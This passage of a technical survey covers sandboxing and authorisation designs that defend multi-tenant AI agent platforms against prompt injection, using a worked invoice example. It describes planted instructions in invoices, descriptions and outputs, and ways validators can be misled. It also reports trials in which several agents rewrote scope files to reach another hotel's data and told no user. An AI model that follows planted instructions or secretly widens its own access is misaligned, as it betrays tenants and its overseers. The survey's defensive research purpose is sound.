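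The processes themselves add very little time. In queries that involved several applications but no exchange between them, planning and memory retrieval took up almost 98% of the additional time, mostly in the spokes. Each additional application brings another spoke, whose model must make its own plan, retrieve its own data, and process the list of every function in the system while planning. The hub's planner also searches the descriptions of all the applications.

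Some of this overhead is avoidable. The tests started every spoke from scratch, but a running service could keep spokes open and show each one only the functions it is likely to need. The tests also granted all permissions automatically, so the results exclude the time a person would spend reading permission dialogs. In a sample of a tenth of the queries, Wu and colleagues put the additional cost at a factor of 1.85.

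### How applications can still influence the hub

Li and colleagues attacked the public version of IsolateGPT and found two ways for an isolated application to influence the rest of the system.

IsolateGPT's hub planner reads the descriptions of all applications together, so a malicious application can include text in its description that makes the planner leave out a competitor. The user then sees only the malicious application's offer and has no sign that another was available.

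The other is the application's output. Li and colleagues describe the public version's hub as containing a second model, the execution manager, which reads each result and selects the next application to call. One malicious result made this model stop the task before calling the remaining application. Another made it report an inflated price for a competitor.

This description differs from Wu and colleagues' paper, which has a model-free operator manage the exchanges and describes no execution manager. But their design also combines results in one place. If the user wants to compare two fares, an extra spoke without an application reads both results and writes the answer. A model has to read text from both sources to do this, so screening messages is the only protection left at that point.

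The objection about descriptions depends partly on whether the descriptions can be trusted. Wu and colleagues expect an app store to review applications before users can install them. Li and colleagues accept that the hub's planning is safe if all descriptions are trustworthy, but argue that malicious outputs can still disrupt execution.

### ACE: planning before reading

ACE (Abstract-Concrete-Execute) prevents both kinds of influence by making the plan from trusted information only. Suppose North's accountant asks ACE to book one invoice.

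#### The abstract plan

A model receives the accountant's request and, optionally, some background from a trusted source, such as the kind of work the assistant does. It receives no invoice and no list of installed applications. The model first invents the applications it would like to have, giving each a name, a description and the types of its inputs and output. These are called abstract applications because they have no code behind them. In another call, the model writes a program that uses them. For North, the program might be:

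```
def main():
    doc: str = InvoiceLoader(filename="invoice.pdf")
    entry: str = InvoiceExtractor(text=doc)
    result: str = LedgerWriter(entry=entry)
    return result
```

The program uses a restricted form of Python, and nothing that happens later can add a step to it. The language allows conditions and simple loops but restricts access to files and to features that would let a program create new code while it runs.

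#### The mapping to installed applications

The system then looks for an installed application to fill each abstract role. A similarity filter removes applications whose descriptions are too different from the role's. For each remaining application, a model checks whether it can fill the role and writes code that converts the inputs and outputs.

Each decision concerns one abstract and one installed application, so a malicious description cannot affect the decision about a competitor, though it could still exaggerate what its own application does. If several applications fit, ACE considers the privileges each one needs. In an earlier preprint, Li and colleagues (2025) prefer the plan that needs fewer privileges, provided it needs none that the other plan does not. For example, they prefer a plan that needs only file access to one that needs both file and network access.

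#### The check of information flow

Before anything runs, a program checks where data could go. Every piece of data has a label, which is a set of categories such as {financial} or {medical}. Every application has a clearance, which is also a set of categories. Write *L*(*x*) for the label of data *x* and *C*(*f*) for the clearance of application *f*. The plan may pass inputs *x*₁ to *x*ₙ to *f* only if

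*L*(*x*₁) ∪ … ∪ *L*(*x*ₙ) ⊆ *C*(*f*).

The output then receives the label *C*(*f*), because the application may have added anything it can access. If the ledger application has clearance {financial}, North's plan may pass it an entry labeled {financial}. A plan that passed the same entry to an email application with clearance {personal} would fail the check.

Some leaks are less direct. A loop might send a variable's value to the network and then load bank details into that variable, so the next pass sends the bank details. ACE therefore repeats its analysis of a loop until the labels stop changing. A condition can also reveal a secret, as when a program writes 0 or 1 depending on the secret's value, so ACE adds the condition's label to everything that depends on it.

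If no combination of installed applications passes, the system stops with an error. The check relies on correct labels, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that it will miss leaks of data the user has failed to label. They also cannot formally prove that the analysis catches every leak, because Python's behaviour is too complex.

#### Execution by separate workers

ACE's orchestrator, which acts as the platform kernel, starts the workers that carry out the plan. One worker runs the plan in a container without access to files. Each application runs in its own container, with only the privileges it needs. When the plan calls an application, the plan worker sends a request to the orchestrator and waits. The orchestrator checks the types of the inputs, passes them to the application, checks the output and returns it. Workers cannot contact each other directly, and the orchestrator can stop any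 that run past a preset time limit.

In ACE, an application's output remains data of a declared type, and no model reads it to decide what to do next. When Li and colleagues repeated their attacks on ACE, one malicious application returned an instruction instead of a fare. The user saw a type error for that application and the correct fare from its competitor.

### What ACE's tests measured

On InjecAgent, none of the 1,054 attacks caused ACE to call the attacker's application with any of the models Li and colleagues tested. They also tested StruQ, a defence that trains a model to distinguish instructions from data, and 7% of the attacks succeeded against its Mistral version. On another benchmark, Agent Security Bench, ACE called an attacker's application in 3 of 2,000 trials. Li and colleagues do not count these as violations because the application suited the user's task in each case.

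These results follow largely from ACE's design, because planted text arrives after the plan is complete. The tests recorded only which applications ACE called, so they could not show whether planted text had changed the data in a planned step, such as the amount of an invoice.

ACE called the expected application in 83.6% of InjecAgent cases with GPT-4o and 60.7% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On the LangChain tasks with GPT-4.1, its results were correct 95% of the time with a single application, 80% with 26 applications and 85.7% on database questions. Wu and colleagues reported 100%, 100% and 95% for IsolateGPT on the same three sets of tasks, with an older model. The scoring may differ in detail, but ACE's security seems to make it somewhat less reliable.

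ACE is faster, however, averaging 21 seconds on the tasks with 26 available applications. Li and colleagues compare this with 126.7 seconds for IsolateGPT, but that figure covers only its slowest queries. IsolateGPT's average on the same tasks was 65.3 seconds, and ACE's use of GPT-4.1 instead of GPT-4 could account for part of the remaining difference. Because ACE compares many pairs of applications, its average cost per query rose from $0.01 with one installed application to $0.27 with 26.

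### What a fixed plan cannot do

The plan can fail because the planning model writes it without information about which applications the user has installed. In their preprint, Li and colleagues give the example of the request "Find my future flight." The planning model invented an application that searches for flights by origin, destination and date, but the installed application searched existing reservations, which is presumably what the user wanted. The model that compares applications rejected the match, and the task failed. An ordinary assistant would have had the reservation tool in its context and interpreted the request correctly.

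ACE's failures with GPT-4o seem to come mainly from not finding a suitable match. On InjecAgent, ACE found one in 84.3% of cases, and 99.1% of those then ran without error.

With a fixed plan, ACE also cannot respond freely to what it reads. If North's invoice is actually a credit note, or refers to a contract in another folder, an agent that works step by step can change its approach or look up the contract. ACE can do this only if the plan already contains a suitable step. To prepare for credit notes, the model could add an application that classifies the document and a condition that depends on the result. Planted text might then influence which branch the program takes, but it could not create a new one. The plan can also include requests for user input, but it must specify in advance when to make them.

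The accountant could read the result and make a new request, but ACE handles each request separately and leaves longer conversations to future work. Its utility scores do not separate the effect of this rigidity from that of ordinary planning mistakes. IsolateGPT's spokes can revise their plans as they go, which is useful for an invoice agent but also means that planted text could change those plans.

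### The planted invoice in both designs

In variant 1, a supplier's invoice contains an instruction for North's planner to fetch South's ledger and attach it to the reply. Suppose North uses IsolateGPT with a document application, a ledger application and an email application.

The document spoke reads the invoice, and its model follows the planted sentence. The spoke's operator then asks the hub for a function that reads a ledger. Booking an invoice requires the ledger application, so the hub's planner had already predicted its use, and the dialog may not include a warning. The accountant might notice South's name in the request, but he will not see the request if he has permanently allowed these two applications to exchange data. If the ledger application holds a key that opens both firms' records, it returns South's ledger. The only remaining safeguard is then the confirmation before the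 reply is sent.

South's protection would then depend on how carefully someone at North, who has no authority over South's data, reviews each request. A hostile employee at North could approve every request.

In ACE, the planted sentence enters the plan as part of `doc`. The extractor probably uses a model to read the invoice, and that model may follow the sentence. But the extractor runs in a worker that cannot reach the ledger, and it can only return a string. The plan has no step that reads South's ledger or sends a reply, so this attack fails even if nobody notices it.

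The extractor can still return an entry with the wrong amount or bank account. If the ledger application accepts a firm's name as part of the entry, a false entry could name South, and North's plan would write to South's ledger. ACE's type check would not catch this, because the name is an ordinary string.

### From applications to tenants

Both designs isolate one user's applications from each other, so a shared platform would also have to isolate its tenants from each other. In IsolateGPT, the hub's memory stores summaries of the user's conversations with all applications, and the hub's planner reads them. If North and South shared a hub, both firms' data would enter the same context. Each tenant therefore needs its own hub in IsolateGPT, including the planner and memory, or its own planners and orchestrator in ACE. As in the WebAssembly design, trusted software must also attach the tenant's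 identity to every request for data.

ACE's labels could help if the platform used tenants as categories. If one ledger application serves both firms and has the clearance {North, South}, its output receives that label even when it contains only North's records, so the plan cannot pass it to an application with the clearance {North}. To avoid this, the platform would need a separate copy of the ledger application for each firm, with its own clearance and key. Separate copies would also keep the false entry out of South's ledger if North's key opens only North's records.

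IsolateGPT limits each process, so a tenant with ten spokes can use ten times as much as a tenant with one. The platform therefore needs to cap each tenant's total use, including model calls. It may also need a stronger isolation boundary between tenants than between one user's applications, because processes and ordinary containers share an OS kernel. Li and colleagues leave container-escape attacks out of ACE's scope.

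## A platform kernel that authorises each proposed action

In the WebAssembly design, the host passes every request from North's planner to the platform kernel, which refuses the one for South's ledger. To decide, the kernel needs rules, a record of what each tenant's agent may currently do, and a way to withdraw permissions the agent no longer needs.

A platform could instead write the rules into the model's standing instructions, for example "never open another firm's ledger". *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) argues that rules written in a prompt fail the criteria for a reference monitor. The model can ignore such a rule, and a planted sentence can contradict it.

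### AgentKernel and its three adapters

In *AgentKernel*, Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026) propose a platform kernel that works outside the model's context. They call it an operating system for agents, but it runs on top of an ordinary one. They treat the model and the loop around it as untrusted.

The loop reaches the outside through three adapters, pieces of trusted software that each carry one kind of traffic:

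- The model adapter carries text to and from the model. The platform kernel labels incoming text with its origin and a level of trust, and filters look for attacks in it.
- The tool adapter carries tool calls, such as a request to add a ledger entry.
- The storage adapter carries whatever the agent saves for later sessions. Each saved item keeps a label that records where it came from.

In variant 1, the supplier's invoice would enter with low trust, and a filter might catch the planted sentence. If the filter misses it, the tool adapter still checks whatever the planner proposes.

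Zou and colleagues label individual items because a label for a whole session would be too coarse. If a session contained one private email and one web page, everything saved from it would be labelled both secret and untrusted. With item labels, however, an attacker who obscures where one source ends and another begins may get planted text stored as more trusted than it should be.

All this assumes that the loop has no other way to reach outside systems, such as a database password in its settings. Zou and colleagues state this assumption and leave it to whoever deploys the system to make sure it holds. For the loop, running it in a WebAssembly module that imports only the three adapters would be enough.

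They are less consistent about where the platform kernel should run. They criticise Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit because its policy engine shares a process with the agent, so a compromised agent could change the policy or skip the check. Yet they also allow AgentKernel to run as a library embedded in the agent's application, and argue that the guarantee still holds because the agent has no credentials of its own. In an ordinary process, hostile code in the agent loop could read the library's memory, including any keys stored in it. A shared platform should therefore at least run the kernel and the agent in separate processes.

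### From fixed rules to hooks in the OS kernel

AgentKernel works out an agent's permissions by intersection. The developer declares the most the agent may ever do (*D*), the operator who runs it grants a part of that (*O*), and the platform kernel adds limits that depend on the current context (*C*). The agent may do only what all three sets allow:

*S* = *D* ∩ *O* ∩ *C*.

Suppose the developer allows the invoice agent to use any ledger and to send email, North's administrator allows North's ledger and email, and the current task allows only ledgers. The agent may then use only North's ledger. If the administrator allows too much by mistake, the other two sets of permissions still limit the agent, but the formula doesn't protect against a mistake that all three share. An agent that starts a helper agent can pass on only its own permissions, and revoking the first agent's identity also revokes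 the helper's.

The kernel first checks each tool call against fixed rules, without using a model. It compares the call with the agent's permissions and with the tool's manifest, which declares the files, network access and programs the tool needs. The rules can also restrict file paths, commands and web domains.

When the rules cannot settle a case, a language model can judge whether the action fits the user's stated goal and can ask a person to decide. Zou and colleagues describe this validator as an optional addition for edge cases.

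The next layer uses eBPF, a Linux facility for running small programs inside the OS kernel, to check what the tool does while it runs. Before the tool starts, a privileged program lists the files and network addresses the tool may use, and hooks in the OS kernel apply this list to the tool and every process it starts. Suppose North's agent extracts text from invoices with a tool whose author hid code in it to send each file to an outside server. The file name in the request would pass the rules, but the hooks would catch the connection to the server.

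Zou and colleagues claim that no process can make a system call outside the list, but they also say that the privileged program pauses processes that violate it. It is unclear whether the pause comes before the call takes effect. If it comes after, some data may already have left.

The hooks do not help in variant 1 if both firms' ledgers are on the same server. The OS kernel treats requests for North's ledger and South's as messages to the same permitted address, and only a check of their contents can distinguish them.

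After the call, a final layer compares the log with the planner's stated plan. It can detect when a planner reports booking an invoice that it never booked, but it runs too late to prevent any action.

### What nobody has measured yet

AgentKernel is a design, and Zou and colleagues report no prototype results or measurements. They say the rule checks take less than a millisecond but give no test to support the figure. They list what remains to be tested, including how long it takes to install the hooks when many tools run at once and how well the layers withstand attack. Nobody has checked the security arguments by machine. The paper also rates AgentKernel alongside six existing systems, although those are running software and AgentKernel has only been described on paper.

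Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Contract-Centered Architecture for Scalable and Manageable Agentic Runtimes*, cite a measured 0.021 milliseconds per request for the checks in a different runtime, whose central rule is that no action may run without a capability token. They treat this as a lower bound for their own design because it leaves out steps such as validating the request's format. Even a hundred times as much would be negligible beside the time a model call takes. A model-based validator would take much longer than these checks, since each use adds another model call.

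### One permitted call, check by check

Sharma and Shah break the handling of a tool call into seven stages. They expect every tool to have a definition that lists its name, version, input format, side effects, required capabilities and rate limits. If an agent discovers a new tool while running, privileged software must classify the tool before the agent can use it.

Suppose North's planner has read an ordinary invoice and proposes to book it. The values in this example are invented:

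```
{
  "tool": "ledger.add_entry",
  "arguments": {
    "ledger": "north-2026",
    "supplier_id": "S-0417",
    "invoice": "INV-2291",
    "amount": "1240.00",
    "currency": "EUR"
  }
}
```

As in the WebAssembly design, trusted software adds the tenant's name, here in the tool adapter.

1. Schema: the platform kernel checks that all fields are present and have the right type. It also converts them to a standard form, so that two spellings of a ledger's name count as one ledger.
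2. Policy: it looks for a capability that covers this tool and these arguments at this time. North's agent holds one for adding entries of up to 5,000 euros to `north-2026`.
3. Risk: it applies limits on sensitive data leaving the platform. The entry stays in North's own ledger, so it passes.
4. Budget: the agent has added 13 of the 200 entries that its task allows.
5. Execution: a worker in its own sandbox adds the entry. It holds the key to North's ledger and can connect only to the ledger server.
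6. Output check: the platform kernel checks that the reply has the expected form and contains nothing that North's planner may not receive.
7. Log: it adds a record that nobody can later change.

The record could look like this:

```
{
  "sequence": 8121,
  "tenant": "North",
  "agent": "invoice-agent",
  "task": "book-week-41",
  "tool": "ledger.add_entry",
  "ledger": "north-2026",
  "decision": "allow",
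  "reason": "CAPABILITY_MATCH",
  "policy_version": 31,
  "result": "entry 5530 created"
}
```

### One refused call

In variant 1, the planner follows the planted sentence and proposes something else:

```
{
  "tool": "ledger.read",
  "arguments": { "ledger": "south-2026" }
}
```

This request passes the schema check because `south-2026` is a well-formed name, but it fails the policy check because none of North's capabilities covers that ledger. No worker starts, so South's data never leaves the ledger server.

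```
{
  "sequence": 8122,
  "tenant": "North",
  "agent": "invoice-agent",
  "task": "book-week-41",
  "tool": "ledger.read",
  "ledger": "south-2026",
  "decision": "deny",
  "reason": "NO_CAPABILITY",
  "failed_check": "policy",
  "policy_version": 31,
  "result": null
}
```

Sharma and Shah require the platform kernel to log a refusal before the agent continues. Repeated refusals can put the agent into a restricted or quarantined state, under fixed rules that an operator can read. An investigator can later repeat the kernel's decision with the same request and policy version, even though the model's reasoning is not reproducible, but only if the log contains everything that influenced the decision.

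Sharma and Shah want the platform to refuse actions with side effects if the policy engine fails. This protects South's data, but if both firms depend on the same policy engine, its failure also stops South's work.

The checks catch some mistakes inside North's own ledger and miss others. The limit of 5,000 euros would stop an entry of 12,400 euros for an invoice of 1,240 euros, but it would not stop an entry of 2,140 euros for the same invoice. A rule could reject any invoice number already in the ledger, which would prevent a simple double booking. In variant 2, every attempt to open the damaged file is a permitted action, so only the budget check stops the repeated attempts.

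### Permissions that outlast their purpose

A capability that is justified when the platform kernel grants it can become dangerous later in the run. Suppose one of North's suppliers has changed its bank account, and the accountant asks the agent to update the supplier register. The agent needs write access to the register only for this change. If it keeps that access for the rest of the run, an attacker could plant an instruction in the twentieth invoice to replace another supplier's account number with the attacker's own. If the agent followed it, the kernel would authorise the write because the capability was still valid, and North's next payment to that supplier would go to the attacker.

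*Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) studies this problem in coding agents and presents PORTICO, a platform kernel that withdraws such permissions. PORTICO works from a contract, written before the task begins, that specifies what the agent may use from the start, what it may request, which events end each temporary grant, and what is always forbidden.

In Santos-Grueiro's main example, the agent has to pass a new setting from one source file to another. It starts with access to the first file, a test file and a command that runs the tests. The contract makes the second source file available on request and forbids access to a file of packaging notes.

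1. The planner requests the second file. PORTICO finds a matching rule in the contract. The planner's explanation can help to select a rule but cannot create one, so a request for the packaging notes would fail however well the planner argued.
2. PORTICO creates handles, which are opaque identifiers that each permit one kind of access to one file for the duration of the grant. They appear among the planner's options at its next turn.
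3. The planner reads and edits the file through the handles.
4. The tests pass. PORTICO started them itself, so it trusts the result and closes the grant.
5. The handles disappear from the planner's options, and PORTICO refuses any call that still uses one.

The file's name may remain in the model's context, but the planner needs a new grant to use the file again. If the planner claims to have finished a step, PORTICO logs the claim as untrusted text and neither closes nor extends the grant. A closed grant can be restored only after a trusted event, such as a person's approval. For North's supplier register, the obvious choice would be to close the grant when the register confirms one change.

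A grant may close while a call is under way. Santos-Grueiro's test system avoids this by handling one request at a time. A platform that runs calls in parallel would have to check the handle again just before the action takes effect.

### What the tests of PORTICO show

To isolate the effect of revocation, Santos-Grueiro built a comparison system that gives the same permissions at the same moments and never withdraws them. Both systems completed all ten runs of the main test and made the same decisions up to the point where the grant closed. After that, they differed completely:

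| Attempt to use an old permission | Attempts | Succeeded with PORTICO | Succeeded without revocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a resource again | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Writing a file, fixed script | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Changing files or version control, or contacting a server, scripted agent | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| The same kinds of action, live model | 6 | 0 | 6 |

The comparison system keeps old permissions valid by design, so these results were almost certain in advance. They confirm that PORTICO's revocation works as intended in the cases tested. They don't show how often an agent would misuse an old permission on its own, because the live model was told to do so. Santos-Grueiro also declines to treat them as estimates of how often attacks succeed.

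The cost of these restrictions is more informative. Santos-Grueiro ran 37 coding tasks five times each with Qwen3-Coder 30B, an open model, under five arrangements:

| Arrangement | Runs completed | Runs that stayed within the task's permissions |
|---|---|---|
| Full access | 97% | 92% |
| Fixed list of permitted tools and paths | 97% | 92% |
| Coarse sandbox | 97% | 91% |
| PORTICO with temporary grants | 87% | 100% |
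| PORTICO with starting permissions only | 21% | 100% |

Temporary grants therefore allowed most of the work that a narrow starting set had prevented, but about one run in ten still failed because of the restrictions or because the model had trouble working within them. Some grants were too narrow, and sometimes the planner had no way to request what it needed.

A supplementary test on real software projects shows the loss from revocation alone. PORTICO succeeded in 31 of 42 cases, while a system that kept its permissions succeeded in all 42. Some contracts had closed a grant too early or provided no way to renew it. The main test on real projects does not show a difference between the arrangements, because they all completed all 14 tasks without a forbidden action.

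In another 17 scenarios, which contained bait for the agent, a forbidden action occurred in every run with full access and in none with PORTICO. This is weaker evidence than it sounds because the same contract determined both what PORTICO blocked and what counted as forbidden. When Santos-Grueiro put a wrong permission into a contract, PORTICO enforced the contract and the violation occurred. The study does not measure how long it takes people to write contracts or how often they get them wrong.

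### KAIJU's four variables

Guerin and Guerin (2026), in *KAIJU*, reduce authorisation to four variables, each under the control of a different party outside the model:

- Scope is the list of tools the agent may use, set by policy.
- Intent is a ceiling set by whoever starts the task: 0 for observing, 1 for ordinary changes and 2 for an explicit override.
- Impact is the tool author's rating of a call: 0 for reading, 1 for writing and 2 for deleting. It can depend on the arguments.
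- Clearance is the answer of an external service that knows which resources the user may reach. If the service doesn't respond, KAIJU refuses the call.

A call may run only if its tool is in scope, its impact does not exceed the intent or the tool's own limit if that is lower, and the external service allows the call. With an intent of 1, North's agent could add an entry to the ledger but not delete one.

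In variant 1, three of the four variables do not block the request. The ledger tool is in scope, and reading South's ledger has an impact of 0, which is within every ceiling. Only the clearance service protects South. Guerin and Guerin emphasise that no single compromise defeats all four variables, but a faulty clearance service would be enough to let this request through.

KAIJU also reports a refusal to the model only as a failed step, without the reason. Guerin and Guerin argue that a model that sees refusals can adapt and search for gaps in the policy. However, the model still gets some information from whether a step succeeds or fails. KAIJU also prompts a model for an alternative when a step fails, so a refusal could trigger the search that hiding it was supposed to prevent. PORTICO returns a general category of reason, so an honest planner can request the missing permission.

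Both systems hide currently unavailable tools from the planner. Santos-Grueiro tested whether this reduces forbidden proposals and got mixed results. In 20 runs, PORTICO blocked 67 proposals, compared with 84 when the planner saw more options. In a separate set of eight episodes, it blocked 48, compared with 39 when the planner saw more options. No forbidden action took place in either comparison, so the protection came from the check on each call.

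Guerin and Guerin measured KAIJU's speed and completion rate on 40 queries, which says nothing about how its gate performs under attack.

### Whether a model should judge intent

Fixed rules work poorly when the right decision depends on what the user meant. Suppose the accountant asks North's agent to send the ledger summary to the auditor, and the planner proposes an email to an unfamiliar address. The agent is allowed to read the ledger and send email. A rule can check whether the address is on a list, but a new auditor's address won't be on it. A language model could compare the proposal with the accountant's request and detect that something looks odd.

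The validator model can also make the same mistake as the planner. If an invoice contains a planted claim that the auditor has a new address, the planner may repeat the claim in its explanation, and a validator that reads the explanation may accept it. The platform can limit this by showing the validator only the accountant's request and the proposed call. But the validator then has less information for judging whether the address is genuine, and planted text can still reach it through free-text fields such as the subject line.

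Zou and colleagues concede that it is not yet known how well such validators resist attack. The available evidence is indirect. Some attacks in Gray Swan's competition worked on every model, but those models were acting as agents rather than validators. Guerin and Guerin cite a study by Nasr and colleagues in which attackers who adapted their methods broke 12 model-level defences, succeeding more than 90% of the time against each. KAIJU therefore uses no model in its gate.

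AgentKernel is ambiguous about whether its trusted computing base includes a language model. The threat model lists none there, but the discussion of limitations counts the validator and one of the text filters as part of it. The second account is accurate, because the validator's answer can determine whether an action runs. It can also influence the list that the hooks in the OS kernel enforce, since AgentKernel computes that list from the results of the earlier checks. If planted text misleads the validator, the hooks will enforce a list that is too permissive, though still within the agent's overall permissions and the tool's manifest.

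The dispute is easier to manage if the validator can only refuse a call or pass it to a person, and only after the fixed rules have allowed it. An attacker who sways the validator then removes an extra safeguard but still can't get a call through that the rules forbid. The validator can still block legitimate work, so an attacker could use it to disrupt North. It should never be asked to decide questions about tenancy, because whether North may read South's ledger does not depend on anyone's intent. Zou and colleagues themselves ask whether the validator could be dropped if the rules and hooks were expressive enough.

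### How narrow the interface should be

The fixed checks can decide more when a request can express fewer things. Having only three adapters limits the number of paths to guard, but a single adapter can still accept very broad requests. Through a tool adapter, a planner could call `ledger.add_entry`, which can do one thing, or `run_command`, which can do almost anything the machine allows. For `run_command`, the schema check would confirm only that the argument is text. PORTICO tries to work out which files, servers and settings a command would affect, and it refuses commands it cannot classify unless a person approves them.

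Every restriction also blocks some legitimate task. If North's agent may only read invoices and add ledger entries, it cannot correct a supplier's address or reverse a wrong entry. Somebody has to anticipate each of these tasks and write a rule for it, or the agent has to stop and ask.

Zou and colleagues argue that strict enforcement lets agents do more, because operators can grant broader access once they trust the boundary, but they offer no measurements. Santos-Grueiro's tests give the idea some support, since adding revocable grants to a narrow starting set produced the rise from 21% to 87% without a recorded violation. For operators who already give agents broad access, however, the same tests show a loss of ten percentage points.

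A narrow interface seems worthwhile for booking invoices because the work is repetitive, a few tools cover most of it, and an accountant can handle the exceptions. A coding agent needs different files and commands for every task, so its operator must either write many more rules or accept tools whose use cannot be fully assessed by fixed checks.

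## Keeping a planner's data requests within its own tenant

The platform kernel refused North's request for South's ledger because North's agent held no capability for it. Many services check permissions less narrowly. If a ledger service lets the planner specify the firm, and the planner's credential covers several firms, the planner can obtain South's data even if its sandbox works correctly.

A program in this position is a confused deputy, a term that goes back to the programmer Norm Hardy. A party with less authority than the program tricks it into using its authority for them. In variant 1, the supplier cannot open any ledger. But suppose the platform runs all its invoice agents under one service account, which may open every firm's ledger. The planted sentence makes North's planner ask for South's entries. The ledger service confirms that the account may read those entries and returns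 them, without any failure in the sandbox or the permission check.

This arrangement is tolerable for an ordinary program, because its source code determines which firm it names, but prompt injection can change the firm that a planner names. Baig and colleagues call such a planner a stochastic deputy and define it by three properties:

- It has authority over more than the current request needs, and it selects which part to use.
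- Nothing guarantees that it selects correctly, and the same input can lead to different selections.
- Instructions and data reach it through the same channel.

Write *E*(*p*) for the set of tenants whose data the credential *p* may open. One successful injection can then reach

Reachable(*p*) = ⋃ Rows(*t*) for all *t* in *E*(*p*),

which is the data of every tenant in that set. If the credential covers only North, the service's check refuses the request for South's ledger, and there is no leak. The problem therefore requires a credential that spans several tenants. In the hotel software that Baig and colleagues studied, managers of several hotels had such credentials. On the accounting platform, an outside auditor who works for both firms would have one too.

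### The ledger tool before and after

Baig and colleagues remove the tenant from the tool's definition. Before the change, North's planner might see this tool:

```
{
  "name": "ledger_entries",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "firm":  { "type": "string" },
      "limit": { "type": "integer" }
    },
    "required": ["firm", "limit"]
  }
}
```

After reading the invoice, the planner calls the tool with `"firm": "South"`. The service account passes the check, so the tool returns South's entries into North's context, and the planner attaches them to its reply.

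After the change, the tool has only one argument:

```
{
  "name": "ledger_entries",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "limit": { "type": "integer" }
    },
    "required": ["limit"],
    "additionalProperties": false
  }
}
```

The server determines the firm from the accountant's login:

```
function ledger_entries(limit, token):
    claims = verify_signature(token, IDENTITY_PROVIDER_KEY)
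    scope = firms_in(claims)              # {"North"}
    return entries where firm is in scope, at most limit
```

The model may still try to follow the planted sentence, but it has no valid way to request South's entries. If it adds a `firm` argument anyway, the server rejects the call. A call without that argument returns North's own entries. The model could still send those to the supplier if it has an email tool, because this change only protects South.

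### From the login to the database

Baig and colleagues describe their design as five invariants, which are properties that the software must always maintain:

1. **Interface invariance.** No tool has an argument that selects a tenant.
2. **Context binding.** The scope, meaning the set of tenants whose data a request may touch, comes only from a token signed by the identity provider, the service that handles logins. A gateway deletes any other claim of identity from the request.
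3. **Enforcement relocation.** A layer below the tools adds the tenant filter to every query, so the author of a new tool cannot forget it.
4. **Transitive closure.** The filter applies to every table in a query that holds tenants' data, including tables that the query joins to the main one.
5. **Egress minimisation.** All results pass through one function that masks personal details, such as phone numbers.

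The security argument combines the first four. No call argument names a tenant, so the planner's calls do not influence the scope. The scope comes from the verified token alone, so it equals *E*(*p*). Every query carries the filter on every such table, so every row returned belongs to a tenant in *E*(*p*), even if an attacker dictates every call the planner makes.

Joined tables are easy to overlook when filtering a query by tenant. Suppose both firms' ledgers refer to a shared register of suppliers. A query that filters the ledger but not the register could show North the contact details that South entered. In the hotel database, one relationship between tables pointed to another hotel's record in 15.72% of rows, and every such record that Baig and colleagues inspected contained a name and a phone number.

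The filter can sit in the database engine or in a single module of the application:

| | Database engine | Application module |
|---|---|---|
| How it works | The application's account can read only filtered views of the tables | All queries pass through one module, which adds the filter |
| Change to the database | New views and accounts | None |
| A tool sends an unfiltered query | The database returns an error | The module stops with an error |
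| Code reaches the database without using the module | The database still filters or refuses | The code can read every tenant's data |

The hotel system uses the application module because changing the production database requires a separate approval. Baig and colleagues tried the engine version only on a local copy.

The guarantee is also weaker for users with several tenants. An auditor whose token lists both North and South receives both firms' entries, or needs another tool to choose between them. Baig and colleagues allow such a tool if it offers only permitted tenants, but this returns the choice to the model. They acknowledge that their goal is to confine a planner to the tenants its credential lists, not to the one it is currently working for. A platform could avoid the problem by issuing the auditor a token for one firm at a time.

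### What 373 trials found

The trials used a login that covered three hotels, while the agent was working for one of them. Baig and colleagues ran them with eight model configurations and counted a leak whenever a tool returned another hotel's data. In one set of trials, the user gave a plausible business reason for wanting another hotel's figures:

| Tool | Trials | Trials with a leak |
|---|---|---|
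| Tenant argument, checked against the login | 41 | 26 |
| Tenant argument, plus an instruction never to retrieve another hotel's data | 33 | 0 |
| No tenant argument | 56 | 12 |

The instruction seems to have worked. With Claude Opus 5, it reduced leaks from 18 of 18 trials to 0 of 18. The other 15 trials with the instruction used GPT-5.6 models, which had refused this request even without it. The result is still compatible with a leak rate of up to 10% and depends on the model and the wording of the instruction.

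Variant 1 is closest to another set of trials, in which the instruction was hidden in a guest's note. With the tenant argument, 9 of 66 trials leaked, all with Gemini 3.1 Pro. When an instruction in the user's message posed as a system directive, 37 of 66 trials leaked, including every trial with GPT-5.4 mini but none with the GPT-5.6 models. A platform that relied on its model to refuse could therefore become more or less secure with each model update.

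In all 12 leaks that occurred when the tool had no tenant argument, the agent changed the tool's scope from outside the tool. The test system kept the scope in an ordinary file, and some agents had a shell. Eleven of 13 Gemini agents and one of 13 GPT-5.4 mini agents wrote or edited a scope file to name the other hotel, then called the tool again. None told the user. A first attempt at detection found the five agents that had created a new file but missed the seven that had overwritten their own.

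The deployed system carries the scope in a signed token, which an agent cannot forge without the identity provider's private key. The server refused every request in seven tests with missing or altered credentials. Claude forged nothing in 15 trials with a shell and 15 without, so shell access alone did not determine the outcome. North's planner from the WebAssembly design could not have edited the file, because its module imports no function for writing files.

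### Paths the argument assumes closed

The security argument rests on four assumptions:

- All data leaves through the filter and the output function. Another tool with its own database connection would bypass both.
- The identity provider lists the right tenants for each user. If an administrator grants North's accountant access to South, the system will enforce that mistake.
- Nothing changes the scope on a database connection after the server has set it. MySQL, the database behind the hotel system, cannot guarantee this.
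- The server never reuses one user's connection for another. A reused connection could carry South's scope into North's request, and the log would show nothing unusual.

Baig and colleagues stress that they have no machine-checked proof or formal model of the system. Their evidence is empirical. An analysis of the source code found that every tool reaches the database through the module. Of 228 automated checks, 225 passed; in the other three, the system refused a bad input but gave the wrong reason. A test with one real login returned no data from outside that login's tenants. All of this evidence comes from one system, run by the researchers' own organisation.

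Filtering can also be slow. A database normally finds a tenant's rows through an index, a sorted list of values and their locations. If the filter wraps the tenant column in a function, the database can't look up values directly and has to scan the whole index. In one test with three tenants, this took 5,781 milliseconds, compared with 101 for a version that kept the lookup. The deployed module handled ten tenants in 1.1 seconds but needed 10 seconds for 15, because the database switched to a worse search plan. The engine version, which is also safer, took 1.5 seconds for 20 tenants. Baig and colleagues attribute most of the module's delay to a missing index but could not test the fix.

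### Filtering documents before the model reads them

A shared search index ranks documents only by relevance, so *Securing the Agent*, by Arceo and Narsing of Red Hat, adds permission to the definition of a search result. For user *u* and question *q*, the search may return only

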